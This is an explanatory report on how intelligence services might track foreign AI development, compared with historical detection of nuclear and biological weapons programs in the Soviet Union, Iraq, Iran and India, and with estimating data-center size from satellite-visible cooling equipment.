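# Why tracking AI development differs from tracking nuclear and biological weapons programs

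## What it means to track a foreign program

Tracking a foreign program means monitoring from the outside what another state is building, usually without its consent. Governments have put most of this effort into nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because a rival that acquires such a weapon in secret can shift the balance of power before others can respond. Intelligence services have photographed factories and test sites from orbit, sampled the air for radioactive particles, intercepted messages, followed purchases of special equipment and recruited insiders.

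Governments now want to track artificial intelligence in this way too. In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, American intelligence leaders called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Three months later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had narrowed the gap with the leading American models faster than intelligence agencies expected.

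### Four questions

An intelligence service that suspects a foreign program wants to know whether it exists, how large it is, what it can do now, and what the government behind it intends to do and when. Evidence that settles one of these questions can leave the other three unanswered.

The main question about a covert project, one whose existence a state hides, is whether it exists. Nuclear and biological weapons projects can be hidden inside legitimate industries because both technologies are dual use, meaning the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes. A program's size is measured by counting its machines, material or staff. Its present capability depends on how well it performs, and a large program can perform badly. For example, a state may have a lot of enriched uranium but no working bomb.

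Intention and timing are harder to judge, and analysts have learned to assess them separately from the rest. At a US Senate hearing in March 2002, the chairman described how analysts did this in an official estimate of missile threats (transcribed in Iran Watch, 2002). They first judged when a country *could* deploy an intercontinental missile, given its technical, industrial and economic means. They then judged when it was *likely* to, allowing for technical trouble, politics and economic delays.

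Judgments about a country's intentions are much less reliable than judgments about its capabilities. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2007) warned in its estimate on Iran's nuclear program that a ten-year time frame was better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions. Despite this warning, many readers took the estimate's first key judgment, that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, to mean that Iran no longer wanted a weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) objected to that inference, noting that information on capabilities is much easier to collect than information on intentions.

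AI changes how hard the four questions are to answer. The leading developers are known to exist because they are companies that advertise their products, but analysts still have to find out whether a state also runs a covert project. Intention becomes harder to judge because a general-purpose model has no single use.

### How services collect information

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *What is Intelligence?*, sorts American intelligence collection into six disciplines. Imagery intelligence consists of pictures that satellites and aircraft take with cameras, radar and other sensors. Geospatial intelligence combines such pictures with maps and other geographic information. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted transmissions, including private messages, radar pulses and the data that a missile sends back by radio during a test.

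In measurement and signature intelligence, specialists infer an activity from its signatures, which are physical traces that an outsider can measure, such as heat, power use or radioactive particles. Human intelligence comes from people, including recruited agents, defectors and whistleblowers, but most of its collectors work openly, as debriefers or military attachés. Open-source intelligence draws on public material such as newspapers, scientific journals and commercial databases.

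Arms-control negotiators use the term "national technical means" for a state's own tools for monitoring a target without its consent, chiefly satellites and other remote sensors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to include whistleblowers, customs records and bank data.

Collectors gather raw intelligence, which *How the IC Works*, an official American guide, defines as information that nobody has yet examined thoroughly. Most of it means little alone. A thermal image of a warm building, for example, becomes interesting once an analyst compares it with a customs record of what went into the building, or a conversation with someone who worked there.

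### Misses and false alarms

Analysts can miss a program that exists or raise a false alarm about one that does not. Given the same evidence, an intelligence service that requires less proof before issuing a warning will miss fewer programs but raise more false alarms. It can reduce both errors only by getting better evidence.

Analysts can also be right that a program exists and wrong about how far it has come. In August 1950 American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs available for use. It had no stockpile of ready weapons that year, according to *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter of the CIA's own history. Since the 1960s, underestimates of other countries' nuclear progress have outnumbered overestimates by ten to one, according to an article on Good Authority, a political science site, with the 2003 claims about Iraq as the major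 exception. The article also cautions that the famous errors are a poor sample of intelligence services' work, because inquiries and news investigations expose failures and pass over routine competence.

False alarms are hard to clear up even when the accused state cooperates. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain why in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A government can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, and can credibly account for a particular team's work, but it has much more trouble proving that no other team exists.

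A correct report can also arrive too late. Warning time is the interval between a usable warning and the moment the foreign capability exists. Wasil and colleagues therefore want both reliable warning signs and early ones, which appear before the other state has gained a meaningful advantage. A related concept in nuclear verification is breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to produce a weapon. Inspectors have to check more often when breakout time is shorter.

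### How developers make an AI model

Harack and colleagues name data, algorithms and compute as the three basic inputs to an AI model. Compute is processing work, or the capacity to do it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and the capacity in chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. The chips are kept in data centers, which are large buildings with ample power and cooling. Algorithms are the methods, written as code, that turn data and computation into a model. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

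The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect and clean the data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then begin pre-training, the largest training run. A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. The model starts as a network of adjustable numbers. Software feeds it examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the mistakes smaller, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

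Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. A thief could therefore steal the product of months of work in an enormous building without taking any of the machines.

Developers then refine the model in post-training. They train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, and they test the model between rounds until it does what they want. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but a lot of skilled labor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from this stage and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question. Outsiders can therefore infer less about what the finished model can do from the size of the pre-training run.

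Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model. Because distillation requires a stronger model to already exist, it helps followers catch up but cannot by itself advance the leader.

Testers have to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools and further training, which specialists call elicitation. A careless test can miss real abilities. Finally, the developer decides who may use the model. It can sell access while keeping the weights private, release an open-weight model that anyone can download, or keep the model for internal use. A developer is not obliged to announce a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at the time.

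### Where an outsider might see something

The stages differ greatly in how much they expose.

| Step | What an outsider might see | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips and building a data center | Construction, cooling equipment, customs and payment records | Who will use the site, and for what |
| Collecting data | Contracts with data workers, heavy copying from public websites | What the developer kept and how it prepared it |
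| Improving algorithms | Published papers, job advertisements, talk among researchers | Any method the developer keeps secret |
| Pre-training | Heat and heavy power use for weeks or months | Whether the chips are training a model at all, and how good it is |
| Post-training and testing | Little from a distance; more through insiders or intercepted messages | The test results |
| Public release | The model's behavior, or the weights themselves if the developer publishes them | Abilities that testers fail to draw out, and any better model held back |
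| Internal use | Heat and power use again, and whatever insiders pass on | Which model is running and what work it does |

Physical traces are strongest at the start and mostly indicate scale. Wasil and colleagues think an outsider who could measure the energy reaching a data center could roughly estimate the number of operations performed there, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. The estimate would not identify the kind of work being done because, as Harack and colleagues stress, the same chips can run many kinds of computation.

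Evidence of what an AI model can do tends to come at the end of development, when the developer releases the model and anyone can try it. Outsiders don't get this evidence if the developer never releases the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists models that companies use only internally among the things outsiders know least about. To learn about such a model, an intelligence service has to use human sources, intercepted messages or the developer's own computers.

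### The analogy with weapons

From their first arms-limitation agreements in 1972 until the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals without inspectors on each other's territory. Harack and colleagues note that states checked every nuclear arms agreement before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 by unilateral means alone. If spying can reveal a rival's AI progress as it sometimes revealed weapons, states could agree on a limit, for instance on the compute in a single training run, and enforce it without posting inspectors in each other's data centers. They could also deter each other without an agreement, since a government that expects discovery and retaliation has less reason to start a project its rivals oppose.

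These two uses require different intelligence. To enforce a cap on the number of chips, a government needs to know what sites exist and how large they are. Enforcing a cap on training runs also requires knowing what the chips are doing. Deterrence requires still more, because a government that threatens to stop a dangerous project has to judge how capable the project is and how soon it will succeed. A false alarm could lead it to attack a data center that only serves ordinary customers.

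In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the analogy most heavily. They expect states to discover a rival's threatening AI project through espionage and to hold it back by threatening sabotage, without lengthy treaty negotiations. Wasil and colleagues rely on it less, treating satellites, energy data and informants as a valuable starting point for checking compliance with an agreement. People who design such agreements commonly rely on the analogy. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that six included satellites as a way to help find hidden computing sites, while only two included signals or cyber intelligence.

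The leading doubters are Harack and colleagues, who consider most details of AI development "invisible by default" and treat spying as secondary to checks in which the monitored state takes part. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onward than rely on detecting secret data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists satellite images as a useful tool but warns that well-hidden sites with strong security would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations require less computing power, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

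## How nuclear and biological weapons programs were found or missed

Supporters and critics of the analogy between AI and weapons programs can both find evidence in the historical record. An American aircraft detected traces of the first Soviet atomic explosion within five days. Four decades later, Western intelligence services missed an Iraqi enrichment project with thousands of employees. They also badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program until a scientist defected from it, and in 2002 they reported Iraqi weapons programs that did not exist. These results depended on what each program had to build, buy or test, and on whether analysts were willing to believe the evidence.

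### The first Soviet bomb

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union secretly exploded an atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. On September 3, an American weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska carried special filters, on which technicians found radioactivity. Much work remained to determine the source. According to the declassified documents edited by Burr (2009), this was the 112th alert from a new detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

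A nuclear explosion splits heavy atoms into lighter radioactive ones, which the wind can carry across an ocean. Each kind decays at its own rate, so chemists can estimate the date of the explosion from the proportions that remain. The Air Force sent up more planes, the British sampled the air north of Scotland, and the Navy analyzed rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. On September 9, the CIA's director could still report only "abnormal" contamination over the North Pacific to President Truman, according to Foreign Policy. Scientists then concluded that the debris came from a plutonium bomb exploded between August 27 and 30. On September 23, Truman told the public that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks," but did not reveal how he knew (Truman, 1949, *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*).

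The debris proved that the Soviet Union had a working bomb and showed what kind it was. It revealed little about how many more the country could make and gave no advance warning. The Americans were also lucky in their timing, because their interim detection network, as Burr recounts, had begun routine operation only that spring.

The analysts who estimated Soviet progress could have given earlier warning, but *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that their forecast became less accurate as it became more precise. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this forecast five days before the August 1949 test and again on September 20, while other officials were studying the debris. Some people who were better placed to judge had made larger errors.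 Friedman and Lockhart recall that Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American bomb project, once thought the Soviets were a decade away.

The CIA's analysts judged the Soviet bomb program by its access to uranium, a scarce material that any bomb program needs. The United States and Britain had moved quickly to control the supply outside the Soviet Union, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little good ore of their own. But the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals, of which Western analysts had no direct evidence.

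Analysts had a strong indirect clue about the Soviet nuclear program. In December 1946 an engineer reported that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was making very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers showed three railcars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. The monthly shipments could support the production of 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than the presumed ore reserves allowed. According to Steury, the analysts trusted the reserves figure and inferred that the Soviet program was going badly.

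Soviet security kept most other sources closed. Analysts also failed to account for spying, which had saved the Soviet program a year or two. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the CIA got a fuller picture of the German scientists' part in the program only in 1954 and 1955, when many of them came home and American and British officers interviewed them.

### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq's program before 1991 is the best evidence that nuclear programs can be hard to see. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraqi scientists secretly explored several ways to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and bomb designers usually want about 90 percent. The scientists put most of their effort into electromagnetic separation, using machines called calutrons.

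A calutron sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter atoms slightly more, so after a half circle one meter in radius, the two isotopes land only about 13 millimeters apart. The method needs huge magnets and a great deal of electricity, and each machine yields little.

Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who uncovered Iraq's nuclear program, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole effort was worth $5 billion to $10 billion and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Yet American analysts had detected no coordinated program, so in November 1990 they judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s.

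Analysts had largely ruled out calutrons, the devices Iraq was using to enrich uranium. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* explains that analysts remembered them as slow and inefficient from American experience in the 1940s. The Los Angeles Times (1991) noted that the nuclear powers had been concentrating on the most advanced enrichment technology, while Iraq chose the process that the open literature described most fully. Iraqi engineers also improved the process with modern computer controls.

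Iraq's purchases revealed little because it could buy the vacuum parts and electronics without an export license, and it ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe as rough castings, which it machined at home. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks civilian nuclear programs, regularly visited the research center at Tuwaitha, where Iraqis were developing the machines. Their job was to verify the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, so they did not look for undeclared work in the neighboring buildings.

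American intelligence noticed the main factory, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but misidentified it as a possible centrifuge or missile plant. The site had no air defenses or multiple fences because the surrounding area was a closed military zone. Early in the 1991 Gulf War, a plane diverted from another mission hit the site's largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. The Americans concluded that the site was important and destroyed it without knowing what it made.

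After the war, the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors. The first team saw from Tarmiya's layout and power supply that it might have housed calutrons, and an Iraqi electrical engineer who defected during their visit confirmed that a huge project existed. On June 28, 1991, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound near Fallujah. Guards kept them out, but some of the inspectors climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then admitted its enrichment work.

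In September, inspectors in Baghdad found reports on the design of a bomb. They found the program's purchasing and personnel records in buildings across the street from hotels where inspection teams had stayed for months.

Davis and Kay had access to the machines, so they could judge Iraq's capability in detail. Iraq had 8 of a planned 70 separators running at Tarmiya, and declared that the plant had produced about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent. At full design capacity, it would have made enough bomb-grade uranium for one or two weapons a year. It remained uncertain how soon Iraq could have had a bomb, and some observers who had missed the program now exaggerated its progress. In July 1991 the Los Angeles Times reported that knowledgeable people expected Iraq would have tested a bomb by the end of that year. The two inspectors later estimated that Iraq had been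 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one.

The discovery changed how inspectors work. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared material. The agency also began wiping surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium and plutonium. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, but that the programs were discovered by outsiders or abandoned before they produced a weapon.

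### Iran's centrifuge plants

Centrifuges, slim cylinders that separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, are easier to hide than calutrons. Davis and Kay warned in 1992 that a state could fairly easily conceal 1,000 or more centrifuges, enough to enrich uranium for several bombs a year.

Iran kept its early centrifuge work secret for years. In 2003 it acknowledged to the IAEA that it had begun the research in 1985. It had tested some machines with uranium gas in a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric, which passed as a watch factory. The program became hard to hide when Iran started building an industrial plant at Natanz, with underground halls for about 50,000 centrifuges.

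In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, exposed the site at Natanz but described it as a plant for making reactor fuel. American intelligence appears to have been watching it already. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images and identified Natanz as a probable centrifuge plant. When the IAEA's director visited in February 2003, he saw about 160 finished centrifuges. Iran did not start enriching uranium in the main underground hall until 2007, so other governments had several years to respond.

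Satellite images alone rarely show what is happening at a site. Krawec (2025), in *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, advises analysts to learn a site's history and technology before they interpret a picture. She gives the example of a Chinese reactor that is cooled by liquid sodium and gives off no visible steam, so the absence of a plume does not show that it is idle. Satellite images of Natanz showed a large excavation, but analysts needed other knowledge to recognize it as a centrifuge plant.

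Iranian workers renovated Kalaye Electric before inspectors could take samples there, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran attributed the highly enriched particles to contamination on imported second-hand parts, and the agency later judged that explanation broadly consistent with its findings. The particles proved that enriched uranium had touched the equipment, but not that Iran had made it.

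Western intelligence services did better still with Fordow, a smaller plant inside a mountain near Qom. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a new enrichment plant, apparently because it had learned that others knew about it. Four days later the American, British and French leaders announced the site, and American officials said they had been following it for years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for roughly a bomb a year. The leaders argued that a plant so small and secret had no plausible civilian purpose. Its size thus helped them judge Iran's intentions, which are harder to establish than the size of a plant, though Iran rejected the inference.

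### India's surprise in 1998

India's nuclear capability had been known since it exploded a device in 1974. American intelligence needed to know whether and when India would test again.

In late 1995, satellites photographed preparations at the Pokhran test range in the Rajasthan desert. The American ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India called off the test, but Indian engineers learned from the episode what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked mostly at night, returned vehicles to their usual places by morning, and hid cables and shafts under netting and sand. Scientists traveled under false names and wore army uniforms on the site.

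On May 11, 1998, India exploded three nuclear devices, and American officials learned of it from the prime minister's announcement. Seismic stations recorded the blast, but this was too late to serve as a warning. According to press accounts, a satellite had photographed signs of preparation hours earlier, but analysts did not examine the pictures in time.

American officials missed India's preparations for nuclear tests partly because India concealed them, but also because they discounted a public statement of intent. The Bharatiya Janata Party, which had just taken office, had campaigned on making India a nuclear-armed state. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, found that American officials had assumed the new government would weigh the consequences of testing as they would.

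### The Soviet biological program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Around 1973 it created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make medical products, but its institutes also developed weapons from anthrax, plague and other diseases, alongside an older network of military laboratories.

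In the program's most visible accident, anthrax spores escaped in April 1979 from one of those military laboratories, in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and people can catch it that way. Émigré reports and satellite images led American analysts to suspect a leak, and the US government raised the matter publicly in 1980 but could not prove it.

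The Soviet Union's false claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk lasted for over a decade. Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found it plausible. Local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson then led an investigation in the city and reversed his view. His team mapped where the victims had been on April 2, 1979, and found most of them in a narrow band downwind of the military compound. Animals had died farther along the same line. The team published these results in 1994, fifteen years after the deaths.

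Even early proof of the leak would have exposed only one military site, not the civilian institutes. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes in Leningrad, revealed them when he defected to Britain in October 1989. He told his questioners that Biopreparat was a cover for weapons work, that it was far larger than they had thought, and that its scientists were working on antibiotic-resistant plague. British and American leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about the program, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four sites. The team saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne microbes, which their hosts said were all for vaccine and defensive research.

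Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. He said that the organization employed more than 30,000 people and that its plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tons of anthrax in a wartime production campaign. Specialists dispute some of his technical claims, but his general description agreed with Pasechnik's.

Alibek also revealed that he and his colleagues had wrongly believed the United States kept a secret biological weapons program after renouncing such weapons in 1969. This belief helped them justify their own program. In December 1991 he toured American sites as a Soviet inspector, and he later wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the visit convinced him the American program did not exist. Both governments had been looking for installations that resembled ordinary laboratories and drug factories, and the United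 States had missed a huge Soviet program.

### The Iraqi weapons that did not exist

Analysts were shocked in 1991 to learn that they had underestimated Iraq, and they feared doing so again. They had good reason to be suspicious, since Iraq had concealed much of its past work until 1995. UN inspectors left in 1998, and for the next two years American analysts saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program.

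In early 2001, American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminum alloy. The CIA believed that Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors. Experts at the Department of Energy, the government's main authority on nuclear technology, thought the tubes were more likely to be casings for small artillery rockets. In a formal estimate in October 2002, most American agencies sided with the CIA and judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could have a weapon within the decade.

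The rocket explanation fit the evidence better. The tubes had the same alloy and dimensions as those in an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army analysts who called the tubes unsuitable for rockets did not know the dimensions of that rocket. Iraq had copied it from an Italian design. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications, but the agency declined because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges.

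Iraq could have used the aluminum tubes in centrifuges, but they were poorly suited to it. They were so narrow that Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges to make enough material for one bomb a year, and it would have had to modify the tubes first. The Energy Department doubted that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, but its analysts still accepted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. They relied on weaker evidence, including a report about uranium from Niger that was based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that the program had restarted.

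The biological claims depended mostly on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American officers could not question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Department's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 reports from him without trying to verify his background or his access to the information.

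The October 2002 U.S. intelligence estimate on Iraq attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to several sources. Besides the main source, three people had supplied one report each. American officials had already labeled one of the three a fabricator, and another later withdrew his story. The agencies relied on these sources when they declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

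Analysts repeatedly interpreted contrary evidence as support for their belief that Iraq had weapons programs. Satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used, so they speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. They treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. A CIA memorandum argued that the inspectors' failure to find mobile laboratories over several years showed how well Iraq had hidden them.

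That last argument is wrong because a failed search cannot make it more likely that the laboratories exist, however skilled Iraq is at hiding them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the laboratories exist, and expects a search to find them 60 percent of the time if they do. After a failed search, the probability that they exist should fall to 29 percent. If Iraq is so good at hiding them that a search would succeed only 5 percent of the time, the probability should still fall, but only to 49 percent, so the failed search is almost no evidence against them.

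Inspectors had real evidence that Iraq was hiding something in 1991, when they saw trucks leaving Fallujah, but in 2002 analysts inferred concealment from having found nothing.

British intelligence made similar mistakes. Stinson (2004) reported in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that a committee under Lord Butler found "serious flaws" in the case for war. Butler said in *Statement by Lord Butler* that officials had to withdraw key claims from informants in Iraq after the war, including reports that Iraq had recently produced biological agents. The committee also criticized how the government had presented its intelligence. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the public dossier of September 2002 left out warnings about the limits of the evidence, and that Butler thought it should not have included the claim that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. Prime Minister Tony Blair accepted the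 committee's conclusions in full (Hansard 2004).

Better information was available before the invasion. UN inspectors worked in Iraq for four months in 2002 and 2003. In SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, a former IAEA official argues that governments ignored much of what the inspectors learned. The IAEA had concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets, and it recognized the Niger documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them.

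After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons and found that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Iraq had destroyed them in secret, so it had little means of proving that they were gone. Two captured trailers that the CIA had identified as mobile laboratories were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen.

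### What exposed programs and what hid them

The cases differ in which of the four questions the evidence answered and in how long the answer took.

| Case | What settled the matter | Main questions answered | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Radioactive debris | Existence; part of capability | Days after the test |
| Iraqi calutrons | A defector and inspectors | Existence, size and capability | Nine years after work began |
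| Natanz | Exiles, satellite images and inspectors | Existence and planned size | 17 years after centrifuge research began, but before large-scale enrichment |
| Fordow | Long-term intelligence monitoring | Existence and size; a clue to intention | Two years before enrichment began there |
| Indian tests | India's announcement | Intention and timing | After the first explosions |
| Biopreparat | Two senior insiders | Existence, size and much of its capability | About 16 years after its founding |
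| Iraq, 2002–03 | A search after the invasion | Existence: there was no active program | Too late to prevent the war |

Baker points out that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear bomb, while designing and assembling one is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A state making its own material must usually build a special plant, and if it then tests a bomb in the open air, the test spreads debris beyond its borders.

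A biological weapons program can avoid the signs that reveal a nuclear one. Its scientists can grow a large stock of microbes from a small sample, using the kind of fermenters that also make vaccines. They can test the microbes without an explosion that foreign instruments would detect. American satellites photographed the Aral Sea island where the Soviet Union held open-air tests, but the photographs could not show which microbes were being tested.

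Purchases can still expose a biological program if it grows large enough. Before the Gulf War, American analysts thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agent, but it had made about 30,000. In 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with records of bacterial growth medium that Iraq had imported in 1988. The medium was an ordinary product, but Iraq had imported far more than its civilian needs required. That evidence and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law the same year led Iraq to admit the program.

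Nuclear programs were therefore easier to detect at some stages than at others. Iran hid centrifuge research in a workshop for years but could not hide the excavation at Natanz. Iraq's bomb design work left no trace that a satellite could recognize, and inspectors learned about it from paper records. Even large signatures did not help analysts who had dismissed the correct explanation, as happened with the Bitterfeld calcium and the factory at Tarmiya. More programs may have been missed than is known, because one that a government hid and then quietly abandoned may never come to light.

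Insiders did the most good and the most damage where physical evidence was weak. In 1991, inspectors could check the Iraqi engineer's story against buildings and magnets. Pasechnik's account became more credible when Alibek, who had worked at a higher level of the same organization, independently described a similar program. The Americans who read Curveball's reports had neither the machines he described nor a reliable second witness to check them against, and they believed him largely because his story was detailed and matched what they expected.

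## Finding data centers and counting chips

Like Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, the sites that leading AI developers need are too large to hide easily. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of such sites, reports in *Data Centers* that Colossus 2's computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a city like San Diego, and has computing capacity equal to almost 1.5 million H100 chips. Outsiders can search for the buildings, as Epoch AI does, or count the chips that go into them.

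### What gives a large site away

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the owner has to remove. Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside, around the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds two other features that help distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory: rows of backup generators along the walls and an electrical substation nearby. These features vary by country; Chinese substations, for example, are often indoors.

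Permit records provide some details that the pictures don't show. In the United States, a data center owner normally needs an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the capacity of each generator. Many local governments post these documents online.

The search usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's researchers learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi. They looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and matched them to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, and came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta one in New Albany, Ohio.

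Researchers can estimate a data center's size by counting its cooling fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given the number and size of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity listed in a permit. Researchers then use the cooling capacity to estimate electrical power, and the power to estimate the number of chips. If they don't know which chips are inside, they assume the building contains the models its owner was buying at the time.

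Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the data center industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type and number of chips or about power use. Epoch AI's results suggest that power use, at least, is easier to estimate than they thought. Its researchers estimate power from cooling equipment, and where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since they had adjusted the method using some of the same figures. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

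### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how these signatures fade as a site shrinks. The table uses their figures for power and cooling, about one kilowatt (kW) per H100-equivalent. It also gives the computation each site could do in five months if its chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Computation in five months | What shows from above | Chance of finding it if nobody hides it |
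|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | Extensive cooling equipment | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a small building | Good, mainly from satellites |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10²⁴ FLOP | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

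The sharp drop below 10,000 chips comes from a change in cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square meters, so a bank of cooling towers looks out of place beside a building that small. A 1 MW site can use chillers common on supermarkets and mid-size offices.

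How much these limits matter depends on what an agreement forbids. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and the most permissive would ban those above 10²⁷. On the table's assumptions, a developer would need a 100 MW site to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP within five months, but only a single container of chips to exceed 10²⁴.

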